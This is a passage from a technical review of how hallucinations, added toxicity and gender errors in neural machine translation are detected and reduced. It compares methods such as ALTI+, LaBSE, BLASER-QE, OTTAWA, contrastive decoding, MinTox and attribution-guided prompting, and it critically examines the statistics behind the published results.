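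Xu and colleagues ran a small test on unscreened text with their own detector, which is also based on contributions. They translated 10,000 randomly chosen news sentences from English into Chinese and checked the 20 translations that each method found most suspicious. Their detector was right in 45% of cases. A classifier built on XLM-R, a large multilingual language model, did equally well, and LASER was right in 35%. When Xu and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of the sentences and kept only those that both their detector and LASER flagged, 8 of the remaining 9 were hallucinations. With the XLM-R classifier in place of LASER, 10 of 12 were. This suggests that internal and external signals lead to different mistakes and work well together. But nobody labelled all 10,000 translations, so the number of hallucinations that the combinations missed is unknown.

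### How the contributions are distributed

Like other researchers, Xu and colleagues expected hallucinations to go with a low source contribution, but their first experiment contradicted this. They misspelled words in English source sentences, capitalised words or inserted a stray token at the beginning, and collected 2,200 cases in which an acceptable Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one. The source contribution, measured by relevance propagation, was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the acceptable translations, by about 0.1.

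The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because the researchers provoked the errors differently. Tampering with the generated words gives the model a misleading text to continue, whereas a model given a tampered source still responds to the source, but in the wrong way. Dale and colleagues found a low source share in fully detached hallucinations, which shows that the first pattern also occurs naturally. However, a detector that looks only at the total source contribution would miss hallucinations of the second kind.

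Xu and colleagues found two other symptoms. The contribution came from a few source words, mostly near the start of the sentence, and it hardly changed from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, the contributions shift as the model works through the sentence. To measure this shift, they divided the output into short segments, averaged each source word's contribution within each segment, and took the cosine similarity between neighbouring segments. If the shares of a two-word source go from (0.9, 0.1) in one segment to (0.1, 0.9) in the next, the similarity is 0.22. If they go only to (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.99, which would be suspicious.

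They fed these measurements into a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters and trained it on about 1,000 artificial examples. They tested it on natural translations that bilingual annotators had labelled, 423 from German into English and 408 from English into Chinese. The scores are ROC AUC, where 50 is chance.

| Method | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution patterns | 91.4 | 96.5 |
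| Same patterns from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R classifier | 45.6 | 93.3 |

Removing the measure of how static the contributions were lowered the AUC by 15 to 17 points, so most of the benefit came from a specific discovery about the model's behaviour. This is the best case for the claim that an internal finding helps detect hallucinations. However, Xu and colleagues left out an important comparison with LaBSE, which did far better than LASER on the other German-English dataset.

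It is surprising that the model's own probability did poorly, since log-probability was the best detector in Guerreiro and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues took their German-English test sentences from European Union legislation, on which they had not trained the model. They observed that faithful translations with rare words could get low probabilities, while hallucinations consisting of common words could get high ones.

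In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) also used attention weights. They compared a translation's whole distribution of attention over the source with the distributions that occur in good translations. Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much weight moves and how far. The method flags a translation as a possible hallucination if its attention is far from every normal pattern by this measure. It needs no labelled hallucinations, but it does need a large collection of attention patterns from good translations. It worked well on the German-English data, and tests in other languages soon followed.

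### HalOmi and its 18 translation directions

Almost all the earlier evidence came from German-English and English-Chinese. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) annotated translations in 18 directions, produced by the smallest version of NLLB-200, a multilingual encoder-decoder from Meta. Sixteen of the directions are to and from English, paired with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba, for which the model had seen no paired sentences in training.

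NLLB rarely hallucinates on clean text in the larger languages, so Dale and colleagues also translated comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They chose some translations at random, some with a preference for suspicious ones, and some because existing detectors scored them worst. For each language, one professional translator labelled the output and another reviewed the labels. Both had to score 96% on a qualification test. A word counted as hallucinated only if the translator could find no connection in meaning to anything in the source and no reasonable explanation for how the model produced it. The translators used four grades, from no hallucination to full hallucination, and did the same for omissions, where part of the source is missing from the translation.

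The score is a version of AUC for several grades. It is the percentage of pairs of sentences with different grades that a detector puts in the right order. In *OTTAWA*, Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) list the scores by direction and add their own method. The table gives their averages. BLASER-QE is a quality estimator built on a multilingual sentence model, and its training data includes human judgements on about 123,000 translations in 62 language pairs.

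| Method | Hallucinations: larger languages | Hallucinations: smaller languages | Hallucinations: Spanish-Yoruba | Hallucinations: all 18 | Omissions: all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 89 | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 |
| Sequence log-probability | 88 | 70 | 60 | 79 | 56 |
| OTTAWA | 91 | 67 | 59 | 79 | 79 |
| LaBSE | 89 | 66 | 61 | 78 | 72 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 78 | 71 | 66 | 75 | 48 |
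| Attention with optimal transport | 53 | 56 | 49 | 53 | 70 |
| ALTI+ per source word | 59 | 57 | 49 | 57 | 77 |

LaBSE, ALTI+ and the attention method each detected hallucinations better than log-probability in German-English, but none did on average across 18 translation directions. Dale and colleagues concluded that findings from a single language pair mostly do not generalize. The attention method's performance dropped the most, almost to chance, although Dale and colleagues had reproduced its German-English results to within about two points. NLLB puts about 75% of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker, but leaving the marker out of the calculation hardly helped.

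ALTI+ is also much less reliable than its German-English result suggested. It scores 97 for English to German but 36 for English to Russian, which is worse than guessing. Scores for single directions are less trustworthy than the averages, because each direction has fewer than 200 sentences. In some directions only about 3% of the sentences contain hallucinations, so five or six sentences can determine the score.

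The model, the texts and the scoring had changed as well as the languages. Even in German to English, ALTI+ scores 80 in HalOmi and log-probability scores 90, so adding languages can't fully explain the reversal. HalOmi's score also rewards a detector for separating a translation with a two-word slip from a clean one, which an average over all the words does badly. The finding that ALTI+ is good at spotting fully detached hallucinations may well hold in other languages, but HalOmi's averages don't settle whether it does, because they pool every grade of hallucination.

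For the smaller languages, external tools lose much of their advantage. The XNLI model, which came close to LaBSE in German-English, drops almost to chance. LaBSE falls from 89 to 66, below both ALTI+ and log-probability. These tools had too little training data in Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, while any translation model has at least some information about the languages it translates. BLASER-QE is the exception, scoring 79 on the smaller languages, ahead of every internal method.

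HalOmi also helps explain the early enthusiasm for source contributions. Dale and colleagues produced a second set of translations by multiplying by 0.3 the output of the attention layers that read the source. On hallucinations from this weakened model, ALTI+ scored 83 and log-probability 72, but on natural ones, ALTI+ scored 74 and log-probability 79. Reducing the attention output directly weakens the source signal, which gives an advantage to a method that measures the strength of that signal. Researchers who test only on artificial hallucinations can therefore choose the wrong detector.

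### Omissions and word alignment

ALTI+ turned out to be more useful for detecting omissions, a problem its users had not been working on. Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation to measure how much each source word contributed to the translation as a whole. If several source words contributed almost nothing, the translation had probably left them out. This version scored 77 for omissions, compared with 74 for BLASER-QE, 72 for LaBSE and 56 for log-probability. The attribution method thus outperformed the best external tools in the comparison without needing an additional model.

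A year later, OTTAWA narrowly outperformed it without using the translation model's internals. Huang and colleagues used LaBSE to get a vector for each word of the source and the translation, then matched words with similar vectors. Ordinary alignment programs are designed for correct translations, so they find a partner for almost every word, even if that means pairing "cat" with "dog". OTTAWA adds an empty partner at the median distance between source words and translated words. A word tends to be matched with the empty partner if all its other possible partners are further away than that. If "Das Zimmer ist klein" ("The room is small") is translated as "The staff were friendly", "staff" and "friendly" should be matched with the empty partner, which points to a hallucination. "Zimmer" and "klein" should be too, which points to an omission.

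OTTAWA scored 79 on both hallucinations and omissions. A standard optimal transport aligner using the same LaBSE vectors scored 72 on hallucinations, so the improvement comes from the empty partner. OTTAWA also distinguishes hallucinations from omissions, while LaBSE's single similarity score drops for both. But OTTAWA depends on good word vectors, and on hallucinations in the smaller languages it scored 67, below both ALTI+ and log-probability. On omissions in those languages it scored 76, compared with 73 for the reversed ALTI+.

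### Translations by large language models

For encoder-decoders, internal signals are still competitive with external scorers at detecting fully detached hallucinations and omissions, and in languages that most external tools don't cover. For hallucinations in general, a well-trained estimator such as BLASER-QE is better. It is much less clear how the two methods compare when a large language model does the translating.

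Recent external methods use language models as judges. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave several open models a source sentence with two translations and asked which one contained a hallucination. They used 100 examples for each direction between English and German and between English and French. In every direction except French to English, either Llama-3-70B-Instruct or Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct beat a much smaller entailment model. Most of the wrong translations came from deliberate changes to names, numbers, dates or negations. Guerreiro and colleagues would have classed many of these as ordinary errors, so the results provide little evidence about detecting fully detached output. The study also didn't test any internal signals.

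External judges have also improved since HalOmi. As the Hy-MT3 figures showed, language models now score general translation quality better than the older estimators, so an internal detector would have to outperform a language-model judge.

Much of the recent work on detecting hallucinations from a model's internals concerns question answering. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained small classifiers on the hidden vectors, attention patterns and word probabilities of six language models to recognise false answers in English and Arabic. When the classifiers were trained and tested in the same language, the average AUC ranged from 57 to about 83, depending on the model and the dataset. When they were trained in one language and tested in the other, detection got worse for every model, but less so for multilingual models such as Aya and Phi-4-mini than for models that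 specialise in Arabic.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports better results, with an AUC of up to 98.55 in English and strong detection in French, Bangla and Amharic. But in one of its two datasets, a different model wrote the false answers, and the model under examination only read them. A model's internal vectors might not carry the same information about a text it reads as about a text it generates.

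A hallucinated translation also differs from a false answer to a quiz question because the error is about a sentence in the model's input rather than a fact about the world. Source contribution suits this kind of error, and in principle one could compute it for a prompted language model by adding up the shares of the source words in the prompt. However, the instructions and any example translations would also have shares, so a threshold that works for an encoder-decoder would not carry over. The published form of ALTI+ also relies on the separate attention block through which a decoder reads the encoder's output, and a prompted language model has no such block.

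## Replacing hallucinated translations

Detecting a hallucinated translation helps readers only if a better one replaces it. The obvious remedy is to have the model translate the text again, and this works surprisingly often for German-English.

### Detect, then rewrite

DeHallucinator, a method by Guerreiro and colleagues, flags translations whose sequence log-probability is low, then has the same model translate each flagged source ten more times with Monte Carlo dropout. COMET-QE scores the ten candidates, and the highest-scoring one replaces the original. In a test on 200 flagged translations, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Almost all the flagged translations that were already correct stayed correct.

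Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that most hallucinations are "bad luck", since the same model could usually translate the sentence when a few of its units were switched off. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to fix, probably because they come from the training data. Of the 44 distinct ones, 4 were exact copies of training sentences, and the others contained long passages that appear often in that data.

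COMET-QE detects hallucinations badly, but choosing among ten candidates is easier, because COMET-QE only has to score one good translation above the bad ones.

Dale and colleagues then tested different ways of generating and scoring candidates. They used 600 sentences, 150 from each of four groups: fully detached hallucinations, strongly detached hallucinations, other errors and correct translations. For generation, they tried ordinary beam search, random sampling from the model's word probabilities, and two kinds of beam search designed for varied output. Beam search repeated with dropout clearly beat them all, and quality was still rising at ten candidates.

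The next table shows the average COMET score of the chosen candidates. This version of COMET uses a different scale from the 0 to 100 one used earlier. On this scale, the correct translations averaged 0.27 before any replacement.

| Scorer | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Other errors | Already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original translation) | −1.23 | −0.97 | −0.59 | 0.27 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.25 |
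| COMET-QE | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| LASER | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.27 |
| XNLI | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| LaBSE | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.39 |

ALTI+ does better than COMET-QE on fully detached hallucinations and worse on everything else. It makes correct translations slightly worse, presumably because a high source contribution doesn't distinguish a good translation from a mediocre one. LASER, XNLI and LaBSE beat ALTI+ in every column.

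COMET is closely related to COMET-QE and may favour its choices, which makes the comparison with COMET-QE less clear. Dale and colleagues also graded the candidates with XNLI, on a scale of 0 to 100. ALTI+ scored higher than COMET-QE on all three kinds of error: 64 against 59 for fully detached hallucinations, 73 against 69 for strongly detached ones and 92 against 85 for other errors. LaBSE scored at least as high as ALTI+ in every group under both COMET and XNLI.

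### What human annotators found

Dale and colleagues had three people label translations of another 200 sentences. They chose sentences like those a good detector would flag, so more than half of the original translations were hallucinations. The annotators saw the original and replacement translations in random order, and the researchers used the majority label. They counted the 20 of 602 distinct sentence pairs without a majority as hallucinations.

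| Translation | Correct | Hallucinated | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Chosen by ALTI+ | 49% | 22% | 29% |
| Chosen by COMET-QE | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Chosen by LaBSE | 56% | 16% | 28% |

Dale and colleagues say hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The rounded percentages give 2.4 for both ALTI+ and COMET-QE and 3.3 for LaBSE. All three improvements over the original are statistically significant.

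ALTI+ and COMET-QE did not differ significantly on hallucinations (p = 1.00) or on correct translations (p = 0.12). LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than either (p = 0.01 for both). It also produced more correct translations than ALTI+ (p = 0.02), but its small lead over COMET-QE could be due to chance (p = 0.53).

A p-value of 1.00 means the two rates were the same in this sample, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The six-point gap between LaBSE and ALTI+ gave p = 0.01, which implies a standard error of a little over two points. If the comparison with COMET-QE was about as precise, it could have missed a real difference of four points in either direction.

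### How much of the gain comes from the scorer?

Neither study included the simplest control, picking one of the ten candidates at random, so it is unknown how much the scorer contributed to the fall from 53% to 22%. The first translations of these sentences were often bad, so a randomly chosen second attempt would probably have been better on average.

If half of the new attempts at a hallucinated sentence are free of hallucinations, picking one at random would lower the hallucination rate from 53% to about 27%, and the scorer would account for only the last five points of the reduction. If only a tenth are free of hallucinations, a random pick would leave the rate near 48%, and the scorer would account for most of the reduction.

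Guerreiro and colleagues tested sequence log-probability as the scorer, using the original model without dropout to score each candidate. It did slightly worse than COMET-QE, leaving more hallucinations and producing fewer correct translations. Dale and colleagues did not test log-probability as a scorer. ALTI+ matched COMET-QE on hallucinations and log-probability did slightly worse, so ALTI+ may be somewhat better than log-probability, but the two studies used different sentences.

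*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025), a later study with a stronger model, gives better evidence on this question. It collected about 3,000 hallucinations by ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 tuned for translation, and compared ways of replacing them. Taking a single translation from another model, with no selection, removed 96.5% of the hallucinations on average across five target languages. Generating 40 candidates and keeping the one most similar to the rest, as measured by chrF, removed 97.1%. The best method, choosing with LaBSE, removed 99.6%.

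Most of the improvement came from generating new translations, and the choice of scorer mattered for the last few percent. The chrF method works because good translations of the same sentence are alike, while hallucinations tend to differ from one another. It doesn't use the model's internals or even the source sentence. However, these results rely on an automatic detector, and hallucinations may be easier to avoid in a stronger model than in the small German-English one.

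Dale and colleagues argue that internal scores such as ALTI+ can reduce hallucinations in languages for which no model like COMET-QE exists, so their case for ALTI+ does not depend on its beating external scorers. Their HalOmi results partly support this for detection, since ALTI+ beat LaBSE in the smaller languages, though not BLASER-QE. HalOmi did not test any method for choosing replacements. A chrF consensus also needs no external model and would work in any written language, so ALTI+'s independence from other models would be a practical gain only if it beat that consensus.

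### Contrastive decoding

Another approach is to stop the model from hallucinating in the first place. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, started from the same intuition as the source-contribution methods. If a translation has nothing to do with its source, it should be about as probable given some other source. Their decoder therefore pairs the source $x$ with a random sentence $x'$ and searches for the translation that maximises

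$$\sum_{i} \log\big(p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - \lambda\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x')\big)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.7. Suppose the model is translating "Das Zimmer ist klein", has produced "The", and gives "staff" a probability of 0.5 and "room" 0.4. Ordinary greedy search would choose "staff". Given a random source, "staff" still has a probability of 0.5, because it is just a common way to continue, while "room" drops to 0.05. The contrastive scores are 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "staff" and 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.365 for "room", so "room" wins.

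This resembles attribution by deletion, but it replaces the whole source and uses the result to choose words. It needs only the output probabilities, so it belongs with the comparison methods.

Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on two multilingual encoder-decoders in 57 translation directions, mostly between languages with little training data. They roughly measured hallucinations by the share of translations with a chrF score below 10. They also tried adding a second contrast, which penalises words that would be probable if the prompt had asked for the wrong language.

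| Model | Ordinary decoding | Source contrast | Source and language contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| SMaLL-100 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Repetitive output fell even further, from 9.3% to 0.7% of translations for M2M-100. The language contrast was needed because the source contrast alone increased the number of M2M-100 translations mistakenly produced in English from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. Using both contrasts reduced that number to 88.

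The method needs extra computation for every word of every translation because the model must also run on the contrasting inputs, whereas detect-then-rewrite needs extra runs only for flagged sentences. It also slightly worsens translation for languages that had no problem. In the four directions between English and German or French, no translation scored below 10 chrF even with ordinary decoding, and the contrasts lowered M2M-100's average chrF from 61.3 to 60.7. Nobody labelled these translations by hand, and a translation can also score below 10 because it is in the wrong language.

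### Training on hallucinations

Tang and colleagues objected that detect-then-rewrite makes a translation service slower and more complicated, since a detector has to check every sentence. They moved the whole procedure into training. ALMA-7B-R translated between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages, BLASER-QE flagged the hallucinations, and LaBSE chose replacements. This produced about 16,600 pairs of a hallucination $y_d$ and a better translation $y_p$. They then trained the model further to minimise, in simplified form,

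$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_p \mid x)}{\pi(y_d \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y_p \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a translation, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term rewards the model for making the good translation more probable relative to the hallucination. The second rewards it for making the good translation more probable outright.

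The hallucination rate on new sentences fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. Both terms were necessary, since the rate was 0.078% with only the second and rose to 3.6% with only the first, almost entirely because of Russian. General quality dropped by one COMET point at first, but by only 0.2 when the researchers mixed in the model's earlier training pairs. The training also reduced the hallucination rate from 0.273% to 0.030% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not among the five languages.

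The same detector selected the training pairs and graded the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Tang and colleagues had native speakers check the flagged translations, and they confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. A separate test for repeated phrases also showed a reduction. When the researchers lowered the detector's threshold to include milder cases, the rate fell by about 75%, from 1.07% to 0.27%. The method therefore works best on the extreme failures it was trained on, most of which consisted of repeated phrases.

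Tang and colleagues' method uses nothing from inside the model. They didn't compare it with ALTI+, so it may still be possible to use source contribution to find the training pairs. This alternative might be useful in languages that BLASER-QE does not cover.

### Added toxicity

Some hallucinations insert insults or swear words that have no counterpart in the source, an error called added toxicity. For example, one model translated "stinky guy" into French with a swear word instead of "puant" (stinky). *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) tried to correct such errors by changing the model's attention while it translates.

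At each step, a toxicity classifier checks the partial translation. If it finds a toxic word, ReSeTOX adjusts the decoder's keys and values, the stored vectors that determine how much attention each earlier word receives and what information it passes on. ReSeTOX takes a single gradient step, a small change in the direction that most reduces a combined penalty for toxicity and for departing from the original word probabilities. The model then scores the possible next words again.

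Across 164 languages, ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by 57% on average and hardly changed the quality of ordinary translations. Three native speakers who compared 200 Spanish outputs preferred its translations on both accuracy and toxicity. García Gilabert and colleagues used ALTI+ to find out where ReSeTOX worked. In languages with little training data, ReSeTOX removed more toxicity when the source contribution was low, with a correlation of −0.39. In languages with more training data, the correlation was only −0.07. They inferred that changing attention helps when the model has made little use of the source, and helps less when the model has learned a wrong translation.

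The baseline for ReSeTOX was to delete toxic words from the finished translation, which left broken sentences. A few months later, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. Their method, MinTox, bans the toxic word and runs the beam search again. They compared it with ReSeTOX on the same NLLB model, using HolisticBias, a set of English sentences designed to reveal demographic bias that also triggers toxic translations. MinTox removed 92% of the added toxicity and ReSeTOX 43%. On ordinary text, MinTox removed 94% and ReSeTOX less than 2%, and MinTox also had the higher BLEU score (17.3 against 16.6).

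These figures favor MinTox because it bans words from the same list used to measure toxicity. But a native speaker who checked Spanish output from a speech translation system found that truly toxic translations fell from 826 to 76, including 17 that the word list had missed. *Seamless* (2023) describes Meta's use of MinTox in its speech translation system. The intervention based on a finding about attention had worked, but MinTox, which bans single words, outperformed it within the year.

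### How often current systems hallucinate

Hallucinations have become rarer in well-resourced languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reported rates well above 10% in some translation directions with little training data. In Tang and colleagues' test, an NLLB model five times the size of the one in HalOmi hallucinated in 1.74% of translations from English, nearly 14 times as often as ALMA-7B-R. Most of that gap comes from translations into Chinese, where NLLB's rate was about 8%. NLLB averaged roughly 0.15% in the other four languages, compared with 0.04% for ALMA-7B-R.

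In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models almost never hallucinated on the older test sets, including Guerreiro and colleagues' sentences and HalOmi. To find failures, they had four commercial models produce 16 million translations from English into 11 major languages. Language-model judges and then professional linguists screened the output, leaving 5,435 hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 translations. The true rate may be higher, since the linguists saw only what the judges flagged. Seventeen models hallucinated on 33% to 84% of the sentences that had led to these errors, but those rates don't apply to ordinary text. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

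The errors have also changed. Two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations in this set were in the wrong language, such as Chinese when the prompt asked for Japanese. Qwen3-Max more often added invented details. In one example, the translation of a sentence about getting a television box for upstairs added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) likewise describes language models making fluent additions that are only partly or minimally detached from the source. Source contribution is poorly suited to detecting either kind of error. A faithful translation into the wrong language draws on the source as much as a correct one does, and one invented phrase barely changes the average.

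Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, still call hallucinations a critical obstacle to using machine translation, and have published about 351,000 professionally annotated translations in 38 language pairs to support work on detecting them. The problem is worst in languages with very little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found hallucinations throughout large language models' translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. In many cases, every translation of conversational medical text was a hallucination. Generating ten candidates and picking the best probably wouldn't help there, because a scorer can't pick a good translation if the model never produces one.

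## Using attribution scores to choose examples that correct gender

Retranslating a sentence often removes a hallucination but is less likely to correct a wrong gender, because a model that favours masculine forms will tend to choose them every time. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) tried to correct such errors with worked examples in the prompt. They used attribution to find sentences in which the pronoun had little influence on the gender of a translated profession, translated four of them by hand, and put these examples before each new sentence. They expected the model to learn most from cases where it would normally make little use of the pronoun.

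They tested Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and mT0 (13 billion), two encoder-decoders trained to follow written instructions, on translating WinoMT into Spanish and German.

### Integrated gradients

Attanasio and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a flaw in plain gradients. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, so it can be zero even when the input matters a lot. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $f$ would fall to 0 if $x$ were 0.

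Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, such as the probability of a word, and $i$ is one number in the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much $f$ changed. This holds in general. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness:

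$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Attanasio and colleagues used 16 steps, so their scores may be rough.

### From gradients to a pronoun score

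One of the WinoMT sentences is "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars." The mechanic is a woman, so the Spanish should begin "La mecánica", but Flan-T5 wrote "El mecánico". Attanasio and colleagues wanted a single number for how much "she" influenced "mecánico". Integrated gradients gives a separate score for each entry in each token's vector, so they had to combine the scores.

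They first merged tokens into words. For each vector entry, they kept the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign, so 0.01, −0.3 and 0.1 became −0.3. They then took the Euclidean norm of the resulting scores $s_k$ over all the entries $k$ of the pronoun's vector:

$$a_{\text{pron,prof}} = \sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

This number is always positive, so it does not show whether the pronoun made the translated word more or less probable. Suppose the vector has only two entries. Scores of (0.3, 0.3) mean that the pronoun raised the output by 0.6, scores of (−0.3, −0.3) mean that it lowered the output by 0.6, and scores of (0.3, −0.3) cancel out. The norm is 0.42 in all three cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, and the norm does not preserve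 completeness. A high pronoun score for "mecánico" could therefore mean that "she" counted strongly against the masculine form but something else outweighed it.

The score also requires finding the profession in the translation. Attanasio and colleagues searched for it with a dictionary that listed one masculine and one feminine form for each profession. For Flan-T5, they found a match in 64% of the Spanish translations but only 39% of the German ones. The search failed mostly because the model had used a synonym, left the English word in place or mistranslated it.

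### Four examples in the prompt

Suppose the mechanic sentence has one of the lowest pronoun scores and Attanasio and colleagues pick it as an example. A person translates it as "La mecánica arregló el problema para la editora y cobró mil dólares." The editor's gender isn't specified in the English, but the translator has to choose either "la editora" or "el editor" in Spanish. The researchers tried three versions of the prompt, in which the gender of this second profession was always feminine, always masculine or chosen at random.

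They chose four examples that covered women and men in both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs. In the prompt, each English sentence comes after "Q", as part of a request to translate it, and the human translation comes after "A". For comparison, they built a prompt in the same way from four randomly chosen sentences that covered the same groups. These are their main results for Flan-T5:

| Examples | Spanish: accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | German: accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
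|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 67.5 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Random | 68.9 | 4.1 | 22.2 | 67.4 | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| Guided by attribution | 72.2 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 69.8 | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In Spanish, the guided examples improved accuracy and narrowed both the gap between men and women (ΔG) and the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases (ΔS). In German, accuracy rose by 2.3 points and ΔG stayed the same, but ΔS moved further from zero, leaving the model noticeably better at anti-stereotypical sentences than at stereotypical ones. Random examples had a much worse effect on ΔS in German, raising it to 24.4.

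The gains were uneven across professions. In Spanish, the gender gap narrowed from 0.41 to 0.17 for "appraiser" but widened from 0.38 to 0.70 for "farmer". The mechanic became "La mecánica", but the sentence continued with "y le cobrara mil dólares", which is incorrect Spanish for "and she charged a thousand dollars".

ΔS also seems to be an unstable measure. For mT0 in Spanish with no examples, it is 42.7 in one of the study's tables and 33.8 in another. That difference is about as large as the deterioration in German.

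### Picking the best of three versions

The guided results above come from the best of the three versions in each language, which was the feminine one in Spanish and the masculine one in German. For the random examples, Attanasio and colleagues reported only the version with randomly chosen genders. An appendix gives the accuracy of all the versions:

| Examples | Second profession | Flan-T5, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, Spanish |
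|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.6 | 67.5 | 51.9 |
| Random | random | 68.9 | 67.4 | 46.6 |
| Guided | random | 68.7 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| Guided | feminine | 72.2 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Guided | masculine | 70.3 | 69.8 | 58.2 |

In the main results, Flan-T5 does better with guided examples than with random ones. When both prompts inflect the second profession randomly, it does slightly worse with guided examples in Spanish (68.7 against 68.9) and clearly worse in German (64.5 against 67.4).

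Choosing the best version after seeing the results inflates a score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose three prompts all have a true accuracy of 68%, but each measured result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the three will average about 69.7%. A method that gets three attempts will therefore tend to beat an equally good method that gets one. In German, the three guided versions average 66.5%, which is below the random examples, so the reported advantage depends entirely on the choice of version. In Spanish, they average 70.4%, which is 1.5 points above the random examples.

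Choosing feminine forms based on the Spanish results would have given 65.1% in German, less than using no examples. Masculine forms would have beaten the random examples in both languages, by 1.4 and 2.4 points. But nobody knows how well random examples would have done with masculine forms, so this comparison isn't fair either.

Attanasio and colleagues report that accuracy was significantly higher with the guided examples than with the random ones (p ≤ 0.01 in Spanish and p ≤ 0.05 in German). They tested this by repeatedly resampling the sentences being translated, which shows that one particular prompt beat another by more than the choice of test sentences would explain. Showing that choosing examples by attribution generally beats choosing them at random would require many guided prompts and many random ones, because the choice of examples can make a large difference by itself. *GistScore*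 (Gupta, Rosenbaum and Elenberg, 2023) calls the performance of prompted models "critically sensitive" to that choice.

The results for mT0 in Spanish are the best evidence for the method. With the second profession inflected randomly, guided examples led to 60.6% accuracy and random examples to 46.6%, and all three guided versions also beat the prompt with no examples. But the stereotype gap was smaller with the random examples (11.7 against 26.5). Part of the 14-point difference in accuracy is because the random examples made mT0 worse than it was without any. In German, mT0's output was mostly empty or in the wrong language when the prompt included examples. This random set may have caused a milder form of the same problem in Spanish, in which case another random set might have done much better.

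### Does a low pronoun score indicate an error?

Attanasio and colleagues based their method on a finding that the models use the pronoun less when they misgender a woman. They compared the average pronoun scores of correct and wrong translations. For women, the relative difference was −14.2% in anti-stereotypical jobs and −13.8% in stereotypical ones. For men, it was +5.0% and −2.6%. They took the negative figures for women to mean that the pronoun had less influence in the wrong translations. However, according to the table's caption, a positive figure means that the score is higher in correct translations, so the negative figures would mean that the pronoun had more influence in the wrong ones.

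The caption may have the sign reversed. The version that Attanasio and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference has the same figures, caption and explanation, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

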